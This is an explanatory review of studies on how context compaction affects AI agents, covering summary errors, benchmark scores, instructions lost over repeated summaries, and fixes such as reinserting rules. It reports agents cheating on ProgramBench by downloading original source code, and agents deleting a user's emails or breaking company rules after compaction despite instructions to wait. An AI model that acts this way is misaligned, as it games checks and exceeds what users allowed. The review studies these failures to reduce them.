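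The limit on actions lowers the ceiling further. A new agent that continues from the cut with the entire history has the same information and files as the reference run had at that moment, so it is as likely to need more actions than the reference run as fewer. Ignoring ties, it would run out of actions about half the time. This assumes that the reference run was typical, and Chen and colleagues do not explain how they picked it from the three successful runs. Ties should be common when only a few actions remain, as at the latest coding cut, but rarer in a long search.

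An experiment with the full history and the same limit would give the true ceiling. Chen and colleagues report no such control in their main results or in the appendices on methods and further results. The best summaries give some idea of how much the ceiling matters. In coding, the highest scores by any summary writer were 80.6% for the middle cut and 90.6% for the latest. If an agent with full history scored no higher, the average summary would have recovered 65% and 76% of the gap, instead of 35% and 51%. The ceiling could be lower still, since a good summary may help an agent finish sooner than the full record would.

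More than 90% of the failed runs in each type of task ended because the agent ran out of actions. CompAct-Bench therefore mostly measures how much longer the work takes after a cut. If a developer can let the agent continue, the cut raises the bill but doesn't make the task fail.

### What goes wrong in the summaries

To find out why runs failed, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol list the information from each history that an agent would need to continue. It listed about 28 items per task, then checked the summaries against the list. The summaries preserved 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the twelve summary writers, but it checked each summary without information about which model had written it. The researchers reviewed some of its judgements by hand.

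Chen and colleagues sort the errors into six types. The table gives the percentage of failed runs whose summary contained each type. A run "stopped early" if the agent failed before using all its actions, usually by submitting a wrong answer.

| Error | What is wrong with the summary | Stopped early | Ran out of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical omission | An important fact or piece of evidence is missing | 47.8 | 48.8 |
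| Factual distortion | A statement contradicts the history | 40.3 | 35.2 |
| Premature commitment | An open guess appears as a settled conclusion | 56.7 | 46.0 |
| Lost resolution | A settled question is missing or open again | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| Progress or state loss | The account of finished and unfinished work is wrong | 55.2 | 44.6 |
| Constraint or goal distortion | A requirement is missing or different | 25.4 | 24.3 |

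Agents often repeated work after a summary omitted information. Among failed runs, those whose summary lacked an important fact were 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat completed work, and those whose summary misstated the agent's progress were 13.8 points more likely to do so. In almost all failed runs, the agent used up actions trying to reconstruct lost information. *CompactionRL* (2026) reports that training a model to write summaries reduces this kind of repeated exploration.

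Chen and colleagues also conclude that distortions make agents stop too soon by leading them to treat guesses as facts. The evidence for this is weaker. Fewer than one in ten failed runs stopped early, and two search tasks apparently account for more than a quarter of those. The table also leaves out successful runs, so it does not show whether any of the errors is more common in failed runs.

One of those two tasks shows how an agent can commit to a wrong answer too early. The agent must name a girls' school that merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a new school with a Latin name. Just before the cut, the agent found Emmanuel College in Warrnambool, Australia, which was formed from two such schools in 1991. But "Emmanuel" is Hebrew, and in the reference run the agent kept searching until it found Veritas College in South Africa. One summary listed Emmanuel College under the heading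 "Answer Identified", and the agent that read it submitted the wrong girls' school after two actions. Other summaries noted the problem with the name, and most of the agents that read them moved on to another school that did not fit either. Only two of the twelve summaries led to the right answer, and both had kept several possibilities open. In one of these cases, the agent found the answer on a web page that reproduced the benchmark question.

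The summaries also repeated an assumption that the agent had made up. Early in the search, the agent had started adding "gold rush" to its queries, although the question never mentions one. The summary writers treated the gold rush as part of the task, and some agents rejected or accepted schools because of it.

In another search task, the cut seems to have helped. The agent had spent 145 rounds trying to identify a literary critic and had tried around fifty people without success. Its history ran to about 700,000 characters, mostly lists of search results. An article containing the answer had appeared in round 22, but the agent never opened it. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary of the history included the article as a lead to check, and the next agent confirmed the answer in three actions. Ten of the other eleven summaries did not mention the article but still led to the answer, within 9 to 30 actions.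 The reference run, with its full history, had needed 49. Writing a summary gave a model a reason to reread the old results, and the summaries listed more clearly what the agent had already tried.

### Longer runs with more room

Salle and colleagues used one harness, OpenCode, and three benchmarks on which an agent can work for hours. In PaperBench, the agent must write the code needed to reproduce a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it must rebuild a program from the finished version and its documentation, without the source code. In PostTrainBench, it must improve a small language model by training it further.

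The first experiment varied the number of tokens at which the harness compacts the history, from 160,000 to 380,000. To compact it, the harness replaced the entire history with a summary written by the same model that was doing the task. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens, showed no clear change on any benchmark. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored about 0.60 on PaperBench when the harness compacted at 260,000 tokens or later, but only 0.38 when it compacted at 160,000. Its ProgramBench score hardly changed, and the PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion.

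The table gives the average number of compactions per run across the benchmarks.

| Model | Compacting at 160,000 tokens | Compacting at 380,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.7 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Gemini's history grew so slowly that its results provide little evidence about compaction. GPT-5.4's results are more informative because it kept its score through an average of 15 compactions per run. When Salle and colleagues grouped the runs by number of compactions, GPT-5.4's score did not decline even after 16 or more, while GPT-5.3-Codex's score declined from about eight onwards.

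Frequent compaction may not be the only reason for GPT-5.3-Codex's low score. In the runs with the most compactions, it kept rerunning the same tests and rereading the same files. A stuck agent produces more tokens and so triggers more compactions, even if compaction isn't what got it stuck. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries, or that models with longer context windows may have had more practice at continuing after compaction, but they could not test either explanation.

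They then compared five methods, with the harness compacting at 160,000 tokens:

- **Self-summarisation.** The working model writes a summary of the whole history. This is the default in most harnesses.
- **Pruning tool outputs.** The harness also clears old tool outputs but keeps a record of each call.
- **Saving the history to a file.** The agent continues from a summary but can look up the complete record on disk.
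- **Removing reasoning.** The harness deletes the model's older reasoning before the model writes the summary.
- **Using a smaller model.** Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the summary.

No method clearly beat self-summarisation. Removing the reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43 but did not lower the scores of the other two models. Summaries by Haiku also lowered GPT-5.4's score to 0.43, and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well with Haiku's summaries as with its own, possibly because both models come from Anthropic.

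Saving the history to a file made little difference to the two newer models on PaperBench, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower with it, at about 0.24. In principle, this should make compaction harmless, but an agent benefits from the file only if it realises something is missing and knows where to look.

These experiments include neither an agent with no history nor one whose history the harness never cut, so the share recovered cannot be calculated. The runs that compacted at 380,000 tokens are close to having full history, because many compacted at most once. The benchmark scores are also weak evidence of whether agents still followed their instructions. Salle and colleagues found that summaries often left out the task's rules, and breaking a rule does not necessarily lower the score.

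### Why the two results differ

Both studies fit the theory that memory matters less when the agent can observe the state of its work. In all three of Salle and colleagues' benchmarks, the agent's progress stays on disk as code, results and trained models, so the agent can reread its files after compaction and continue. The most similar condition in CompAct-Bench is coding with the latest cut, when most of the edits already existed. The success rate there reached 86.1%. CompAct-Bench's average is much lower because it includes search, where nothing survives outside the context, and coding tasks cut before the agent had changed anything.

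Compaction can fail almost completely when the files don't help and the task depends on every detail. In an earlier test cited by Salle and colleagues, a compacting agent built on GPT-5 scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, where the answer depends on a few documents, but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where it depends on almost every line of the input.

The size of the summary also differed. Chen and colleagues limited the summary to 10% of the history, even when the history was short. In the early coding tasks, this left about 230 tokens to summarize a history of 2,300, which no harness would normally compact. Salle and colleagues let the model decide how much to write. Its summary may have been a smaller fraction of 160,000 tokens, but it had room for every file name and decision the model thought useful.

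Time probably mattered at least as much. In CompAct-Bench, an agent that spends three actions rereading files may fail for that reason alone. Salle and colleagues gave their agents ten hours on PaperBench and PostTrainBench, and six on ProgramBench. PaperBench scores level off within the first few hours, so an agent could lose a lot of time after each compaction and still finish with the same score. PaperBench also gives partial credit, while CompAct-Bench counts a nearly finished task as a failure.

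Finally, Salle and colleagues can rule out a collapse for the two newer models, but they could have missed a loss of several points. They used three of PaperBench's 20 papers and ran each configuration twice per task, so each PaperBench score for a model comes from about six runs. They used only two ProgramBench tasks. The scores also leave out runs that produced no valid submission, which were common on ProgramBench and PostTrainBench.

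Belcak and colleagues help separate these explanations because they compared compaction with full history on many short tasks. Their harness compacted the conversation whenever it reached a threshold between 6,000 and 36,000 tokens. They did not tie the number of actions to an earlier run. In another version, the agent took a single action, updated its summary and started again with a new context. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on SWE-bench Verified and the 89-task Terminal-Bench 2.1.

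| Benchmark and model | Full history | Best compaction threshold | New context after every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.0 | 74.8 | 70.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 88.8 | 82.4 |
| Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.2 | 52.8 | 51.8 |
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6 | 88.8 | 84.3 |

Even with a new context after every action, neither model lost more than 3.3 points. CompAct-Bench's coding tasks also come from SWE-bench Verified, so the losses on them probably come from the tight limits on actions and summary length rather than from compaction itself. Across six benchmarks and all thresholds, scores changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 points relative to full history. One of the six, FRAMES, is a search benchmark where agents combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, so search agents can also cope with compaction, at least when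 they have time to look something up again.

The apparent gains from compaction are less certain. Belcak and colleagues chose the best of four thresholds after seeing the results, which favours compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified with its best threshold, 36,000 tokens, but its context peaked at only 22,000 or 23,000 tokens in the median run. More than half of its runs therefore never compacted, and most of the gain probably has another cause, such as chance. Claude Opus 4.5 did best with a threshold of 18,000 or 24,000 tokens, which most of its runs reached.

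Belcak and colleagues did not test an agent without memory either. But if an agent performs as well with a summary as with the full history, the summary recovers the whole memory gap. That gap may be small on coding tasks when the agent has files and enough time. In CompAct-Bench, the agent with no history and a strict limit on actions still solved 58% to 72% of the coding tasks when it kept the files.

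### Leaving out old tool outputs

A harness can shorten the history without having a model summarise it. Most of a coding agent's context is tool output, such as file contents and test results. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) reports that tool outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn in preliminary tests. *Observation masking*, a form of tool-result clearing, removes all but the latest outputs and keeps the agent's reasoning and a record of every action.

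Lindenbauer and colleagues compared masking, summaries and full history on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Masking kept the latest ten tool outputs. For summaries, a model summarised 21 turns at a time and left the latest ten unchanged. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 ($1.12) | 15.0 ($0.55) | 16.0 ($0.50) |
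| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0 ($0.51) | 24.6 ($0.46) | 24.8 ($0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 ($1.29) | 54.8 ($0.61) | 53.8 ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 ($0.41) | 35.6 ($0.18) | 36.0 ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4 ($0.56) | 36.4 ($0.24) | 31.4 ($0.25) |
| **Average** | **33.3** | **33.3** | **32.4** |

On average, masking old tool outputs matched keeping the full history at about half the cost, and summaries did no better than masking. This suggests that the agents rarely needed to see old tool outputs again, or could easily get them back. The models are old, but Salle and colleagues also found that pruning tool outputs made little difference to PaperBench scores with newer models.

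Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking is an exception. Its solve rate fell 4 points with masking and 9 points with summaries. Lindenbauer and colleagues mark both drops as statistically significant in their table, although they write that neither method significantly reduces the solve rate. Without thinking, the same model did slightly better with a shortened history, and they do not explain the difference.

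Summaries also tended to make runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking took an average of 52 turns with summaries, 50 with full history and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that a summary can hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to give up, so the agent may continue with an approach that isn't working. Writing the summaries increased the cost of a task by up to 7%.

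Masking needs adjusting to the harness. Lindenbauer and colleagues tried it on 50 tasks in another harness, OpenHands, and found that keeping the latest ten outputs worked much worse than summaries. Masking did about as well as summaries once they kept 58. They think ten was too few because OpenHands leaves failed attempts at a command in the history, so the latest ten outputs can be mostly error messages. Masking also only slows the growth of the context, because the agent's reasoning and actions keep accumulating, so a long enough task will still need a summary. It suits coding especially well because tool outputs are long and the agent can usually get them again. In a conversation with a customer, most of the context is what the customer said, and replacing that with a placeholder would remove information the agent can't get any other way.

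## What summaries leave out

A task score reflects only what the tests check, so it can miss a broken rule. In the long runs by Salle and colleagues, two newer models kept their scores through repeated compaction, but their summaries often omitted the task's rules.

### Missing rules on ProgramBench

In ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds an existing program, the first message contains three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the existing program's source or binary into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation instead of wrapping the existing program. After compaction, the summary replaces that message, so a rule stays in the context only if the summary includes it.

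Salle and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 read each summary and count the missing rules. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth, 2.41 from the fifteenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Each figure includes rules lost in earlier compactions. A researcher who labelled 110 summaries mostly agreed with Sonnet. In 16 of their 21 disagreements, Sonnet had counted a rule as present that the researcher considered missing, so the true losses may be slightly larger.

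| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

Differences between models probably exaggerate the rise in omitted rules over successive summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex compacted much more often than Opus, so the later averages come mostly from models that omit more rules. The figure for the thirtieth summary is close to GPT-5.3-Codex's overall average, and few runs lasted that long. But both GPT models already omitted more than one rule from the first summary, even though the prompt asked for constraints that should persist.

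Some agents cheated, for example by downloading the original source code. The cheating began before the first compaction, while the rules were still in the context, so Salle and colleagues caution that missing rules cannot explain why it started. The cheating may instead have caused the omissions, since an agent that is already downloading the source has little reason to write "no internet access" in its summary. The rule counts also include a task that the researchers left out of their main scores because agents cheated on it so often, which could have raised the number of missing rules.

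### Instructions from real users

Salle and colleagues took 44 sessions that included a compaction from SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions between real users and agents. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had set before the compaction and that still applied. A model then checked whether the next summary included each one. The summaries omitted 19% of the constraints, or 24.5% when a model from a different family did the checking.

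Summaries omitted some types of instruction much more often than others. They left out 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, compared with 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of exclusions, which put something off limits. The two higher rates come from fairly small groups, because about 96 of the 269 constraints were feature requirements and the rest were split among six other categories.

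Salle and colleagues suggest that the model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and an agent can often continue without the rules about how to do it properly. In the payment example, the list of unfinished files helps the agent convert the next file, but the user's request to leave the subscriptions code alone does not. The agent can also see what it has built by reading the finished code, but the files usually contain no sign of what it was told to leave alone. The study did not check whether the agents went on to break the missing instructions.

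### Why another test found much larger losses

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that only 17% of instructions survived a single compaction, compared with 81% in SWE-chat. They studied *side constraints*, which limit how an assistant does its work without changing the goal. If a user says "Email Sarah, and from now on show me a draft before sending anything," emailing Sarah is the task and showing drafts first is the side constraint.

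The researchers wrote 15 side constraints and added each to the first user message of long histories from three settings (tool use, web research and ordinary chat). Most histories were about 100,000 tokens long, but those for GPT-5.4-mini were 220,000. GPT-5.4 labelled whether the compacted version still contained the constraint, and its labels matched a human annotator's on all 50 examples checked by both.

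The table shows the percentage of constraints that survived. LLMLingua-2 shortens text by deleting words it predicts are unimportant. The "Anthropic" prompt is a general request for a summary, while the "Pi" prompt, which the OpenClaw agent uses, has a section for constraints and preferences.

| Compaction method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
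| LLMLingua-2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The 17% matches the unweighted average of these 24 results, so it depends on which methods the researchers included. The first two methods do not write summaries and kept almost nothing. The open-weight models (Gemma, Qwen and gpt-oss) kept an average of 9%, and GPT-5.4-mini kept 50%.

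The histories were also hard to summarise. The methods compressed 100,000 tokens by a factor of 182 on average, to around 550 tokens. With 10,000-token histories, about 90% of constraints survived in the tool-use setting, although the summaries were nearly as long as those of the 100,000-token histories. Constraints placed at the very start were harder to preserve. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, 36% of constraints survived from the first user message, 57% from the middle one and 80% from the last. In SWE-chat, users could give instructions at any point in a session.

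Each chat history also joined about 128 separate conversations, so it would be reasonable to assume that an instruction from the first no longer applied. This does not explain all of the losses, because the 100,000-token research histories were single unbroken runs. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that occurred naturally in software issues, using coding runs on those issues. The best method kept 28.6% of the constraints, but this test did not include GPT-5.4-mini.

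### When the agent breaks a missing rule

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that she had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete emails from her inbox. Wang and colleagues built an experiment around a similar situation. They had a gpt-oss-120b agent review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". After compaction, they sent it a message to continue that did not authorise any deletions.

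The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). It deleted emails in only two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8%).

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) compared all three conditions. In each of nine tasks, a session began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and ended with a request that would break it. Across seven models, the agents broke the rule in 47% of runs when nobody had stated it, 30% after compaction and never with the full history. The summaries therefore closed 36% of the gap in rule-following, or (47 − 30)/47.

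GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none after Chen put the rule back into the same summary. The model that wrote the summaries mattered more than the agent that used them. When GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, three agents broke rules in 7% to 13% of runs. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote them, the same agents broke rules in 33% to 93% of runs.

The losses were concentrated in rules that a model would not follow by default. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules against things models often refuse to do anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. The summaries in these tests were very short. As Chen reduced the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Ordinary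 summaries can be longer, so the 30% violation rate probably overstates the rate in most products.

An agent can also ignore a constraint that is still in its full history. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, models chose between an answer that followed the side constraint and one that broke it. Qwen3-30B chose the answer that followed it 44.5% of the time when the constraint was absent, 45.7% when it was at the start of a full history, and 59.8% after compaction. Most summaries had omitted the constraint, but the shorter context may have made it easier to notice in the summaries that kept it.

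The results were much worse when gpt-oss-120b had to write its own response or tool call instead of choosing an answer. It followed 73.4% of constraints with the full history, 31.8% after compaction and 27.8% when the constraint had never appeared. The summary therefore recovered 9% of the gap, compared with 26% on the multiple-choice test for the same six constraints. These percentages exclude responses that the judge could not classify.

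### Summaries of summaries

Codex displays a warning that multiple compactions can make the model less accurate, as Tirmazi and colleagues note. The harness discards the original history after the first compaction, so the second summary can draw only on the first summary and later events. A fact omitted from the first summary is lost unless a user repeats it or the agent finds it again in the environment.

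Suppose each compaction keeps 90% of the instructions that are still in the context. The share left after *n* compactions is

$$0.9^n$$

Even this fairly high rate leaves only 35% after ten compactions. The table compares the calculation with two experiments, the ProgramBench rule count and one from *Facts as First Class Objects*. For the second, Zahn and Chana placed 20 unusual project decisions, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three, in an 88-turn conversation. They then summarised the conversation three times, with more work after each summary.

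| Compactions | Constant 90% survival | Project decisions kept (%) | ProgramBench rules kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 91 | 69 |
| 2 | 81 | 62 | – |
| 3 | 73 | 46 | – |
| 10 | 35 | – | 36 |
| 15 | 21 | – | 20 |
| 30 | 4 | – | 12 |

The rate varied in both experiments. The first summary of the project decisions kept 91% of them, the second kept 68% of those remaining, and the third kept 74% of those still left. Total compression rose from 9-fold to 31-fold over the three rounds, so the old decisions shared limited space with a growing amount of new work.

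The ProgramBench rules followed the opposite pattern. The first summary lost 31% of them, but from then until the tenth the average loss was only about 7% per compaction. The close match with the 90% calculation at the tenth and fifteenth summaries is therefore partly luck. Losses may slow because once a rule is in the instructions section of a summary, the model writing the next summary can copy it. The average also combines models that lose rules quickly with models that rarely lose them, which makes it fall quickly at first and then level off.

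*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that an agent's errors grow faster than the number of compactions, because a mistake in one summary affects what goes into the next. These two curves do not test that prediction, because they measure what is in the summaries, not how well the agent works. GPT-5.4's steady scores after 16 or more compactions are evidence against it, at least for tasks where the agent can reread its files.

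Losses also vary with the kind of information. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), three rounds of compaction left 62.0% of general knowledge, 36.3% of corrections to how the agent worked, and 31.5% of facts about specific events. Instructions about how to work were poorly retained, as they were in SWE-chat.

Even one compaction can cause severe losses when every detail matters. Zahn and Chana had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compress 2,000 invented drug measurements from 111,000 characters to about 3,000, then asked for 20 of the values. The model answered 8 correctly and said it did not have the other 12, so they report that compaction destroyed 60% of the facts. The true loss must be larger, because keeping 40% of the measurements would mean storing 800 of them in under four characters each, which is hardly enough for a value like "47.3". In a second test, the same model answered 25% of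 questions after twofold compression and none after fivefold. Twenty questions are too few for a precise estimate, but both tests show that prose summaries store tables of numbers poorly.

### Ways to keep instructions

Asking the summary writer to preserve constraints helps only partly. When Wang and colleagues added an explicit request to the Anthropic prompt in the chat setting, the survival rate rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B. Users can make an instruction more likely to survive by marking it as important or repeating it, but the benefit of repetition levelled off after about 30 mentions.

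Keeping instructions out of the summary works much better. Chen had the harness store each rule word for word and insert it again after every compaction, which reduced violations from 30% to zero and used about 47 tokens. When the rule was in the system message, which the harness did not compact, compaction did not increase violations. Developers who know the rules in advance can therefore protect them with few extra tokens.

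Rules that users give during a conversation are harder to protect, because the system has to recognise them first. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read every user message and copy lasting instructions into a separate list, which the harness added after each summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the constraints in the three settings. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%, close to the level reached when the researchers supplied the constraint themselves.

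The published method adds instructions to the list but has no step for removing them. If a user says "don't delete anything until I tell you to" and later gives permission, the old ban could stay in the list after every compaction. The agent would then have to work out that the newer message overrides it.

Simple pattern-matching software can recognise some constraints that compression would remove. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) used text patterns to find constraints in agents' configuration files and put them back after LLMLingua-2 had compressed the text. The share of constraints preserved rose from 55% to 83% at the mildest of three compression levels and from 2% to 60% at the most severe.

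An agent may break a rule even when the rule is in its context. In the inbox experiment, restating the instruction immediately after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In at least one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out.

Keeping the original request word for word avoids that conflict, at least for tasks that the user states once. Belcak and colleagues found that the compactions that best preserved accuracy contained an exact or near-exact copy of the task, the agent's current plan and a list of conditions for finishing. They used this structure in the experiments where compaction caused little or no loss in performance, so those results may not apply to a harness that also summarises the task. CompAct-Bench also kept the original task in context, as did Lindenbauer and colleagues' comparison of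 masking and summaries, so both are poor tests of whether compaction preserves instructions.

A harness can avoid summaries of summaries by keeping original text longer. *CliffCompaction* (2026) keeps user instructions and the model's own messages unchanged for two compaction periods, then drops them. This prevents gradual distortion, but an instruction that the user gave only once would eventually disappear.

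Facts need a different remedy, because there are usually too many to insert after every compaction. Zahn and Chana stored each fact in a database under its subject and property, and the model could retrieve every one after compaction. This works well when a question names the fact needed to answer it. It is less certain to help with a ban on a particular database program, because the agent must think to look for a ban before it chooses the program.

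*Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) tested a harness that supplies stored notes without waiting for the agent to request them. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw ten facts once, in a file that the experimenters then deleted, and worked through a long series of file checks with repeated compaction. Without notes, 106 summaries contained none of the facts, and only two contained all ten, after the facts had accidentally reappeared. With notes, the harness reinserted all ten facts whenever the agent resumed, 139 times in total. Even then, 85 summaries contained none of the facts and 53 contained all ten, but the agent did not depend on the summaries.

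Training can also move information from the context into the model's weights. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, a model trained on facts from earlier conversations retained 94.3% of general knowledge and 78.2% of facts about specific events, far more than remained after three rounds of compaction. The experiment used many rephrased versions of each fact and tested recall with direct questions, so it does not show whether the model would apply an instruction without a reminder.

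## Models trained to work from summaries

A score may drop after compaction because the summary lacks something the task needs, which would hurt any model. The model may also be bad at writing summaries and continuing from them because it was never trained to, which could be fixed. Salle and colleagues raised the second possibility but could not test it. A proper test would require training one version of the same model with summaries and another without, then running each version with and without them.

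### How compaction enters training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to repeat choices that led to high scores. In ordinary training, a run ends when the context window is full, so the model never practises continuing from a summary. *CompactionRL* extends the run past that point:

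1. The model works on a coding task until fewer than 10,240 tokens of its window remain.
2. The harness asks for a summary, and the model writes one that covers the request, the files it has changed, the errors it has met and the work still to do.
3. The harness starts a new context with the summary and the last two turns word for word, and the model continues. This can happen up to three times.
4. When the run ends, tests check whether the task is solved. The algorithm applies this one result to everything the model wrote, including its summaries.

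During training, the model learns what to put in its summaries from whether its runs succeed, and nobody grades the summaries themselves. If summaries that leave out the name of a failing test tend to come before failed runs, the model gradually becomes less likely to write such summaries.

The algorithm also has to decide how much credit an early summary deserves for a result that came much later. For each token, it estimates an *advantage*, which is how much better the run turned out than a second network had predicted at that point. If it treated each stretch between compactions as a separate run, the final result would seem to follow directly after the first summary, even if the model then wrote another 30,000 tokens. CompactionRL therefore shrinks the advantage of earlier stretches:

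$$\hat{A}_{s,i} = (\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}}\, A^{\text{loc}}_{s,i}$$

Here *A*ˡᵒᶜ is the advantage of token *i* calculated within stretch *s* alone, *N* is the number of tokens the model wrote in later stretches, and γλ is slightly below 1. With γλ at 0.99998, for example, 30,000 later tokens would reduce the credit to 55%. Without this correction, the trained model scored 63.0% on SWE-bench Verified instead of 66.4%.

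A second adjustment gives every token equal weight, because averaging over stretches would give runs with many compactions more influence than runs with few. Without this adjustment, the score was 60.0%, almost the same as before training.

### Full history and summaries after training

To test how much the summaries mattered, CompactionRL first had GLM-4.7-Flash attempt 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks while different models wrote its summaries. It solved 50.5% with its own summaries, 49.0% with those of Qwen3-30B and 55.5% with those of Qwen3.5-27B. Changing the summarizer therefore made a difference of up to 13 tasks, even though the average run had only about one summary. Some of that difference may come from a stronger model's help rather than better memory.

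The most useful comparison uses GLM-4.5-Air, a larger model with 106 billion parameters. The team trained one copy with its full history in a 160,000-token window and another with compaction in an 80,000-token window, then tested each copy both ways. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| Reinforcement learning | SWE-bench, full history | SWE-bench, compaction | Terminal-Bench, full history | Terminal-Bench, compaction |
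|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5 | 59.8 | 20.6 | 21.3 |
| With full history | 64.0 | 62.8 | 22.1 | 23.2 |
| With compaction | 61.8 | 66.4 | 24.2 | 26.2 |

Before this training, compaction did not lower GLM-4.5-Air's performance, which agrees with the results for untrained compaction on coding tasks. After training, each copy did best on SWE-bench in the format it had practised. The copy trained with compaction scored 4.6 points lower with its full history than with compaction. So on SWE-bench, a model can be unaccustomed to long histories as well as to summaries.

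When each copy works in the format it was trained in, compaction leads by 2.4 points on SWE-bench and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench. These are leads of about five tasks out of 200 and four out of 89, so they are weak evidence that summaries are better than full history. The agent with compaction could also use four windows of 80,000 tokens, or 320,000 in all, while the full-history agent had 160,000. The paper treats 160,000 tokens as enough for a complete run but does not report how many runs reached that limit.

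Part of the improvement over the untrained model comes from the longer runs that compaction allows. In a single 80,000-token window without compaction, the model trained with compaction solved 59.1% of the SWE-bench tasks, barely more than the 57.8% before training. Allowing one compaction raised its score to 65.3%, and allowing three raised it to 66.4%. Training mainly taught the model to make use of a longer run.

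The smaller GLM-4.7-Flash gives clearer evidence that ordinary training can leave a model unprepared to work from summaries. Before that training, switching compaction on raised its SWE-bench score from 47.3% to 50.5%. Training without compaction raised its single-window score to 52.5%, but switching compaction on then lowered the score to 48.2%, even though the model could work for longer. By contrast, compaction helped GLM-4.5-Air both before and after ordinary training.

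### Writing summaries and using them

A model could improve by writing better summaries or by making better use of the ones it has. To separate the two effects, CompactionRL trained a version that worked from its own summaries but was not rewarded or penalized for writing them. All scores below were measured with compaction.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Trained to use summaries | Trained to use and write them |
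|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench | 50.5 | 54.5 | 56.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench | 59.8 | 64.5 | 66.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench | 13.5 | 12.4 | 20.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench | 21.3 | 21.7 | 26.2 |

On SWE-bench, more than 70% of the improvement came without training in writing summaries. On Terminal-Bench, nearly all of the improvement came from that training, although the differences there are only four to seven tasks.

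Training also changed GLM-4.5-Air's summaries, which grew longer when the model received credit for them and shorter when it didn't. Claude Opus 5 graded summaries from 79 tasks on a scale of 0 to 5. The model trained with compaction averaged 3.52, compared with 3.30 for one trained without it. The largest improvement was in preserving the task's requirements, from 3.67 to 4.00. In one run, the model trained without compaction described an old database failure as current in its summary, although a later test had passed. The agent that continued from that summary kept debugging the resolved problem and failed the task.

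This kind of training can only teach a model to keep information that affects the score, so it may do little to preserve the process instructions that summaries of real coding sessions often omit. The paper does not measure separately whether those instructions are kept.

### Equal training for both formats

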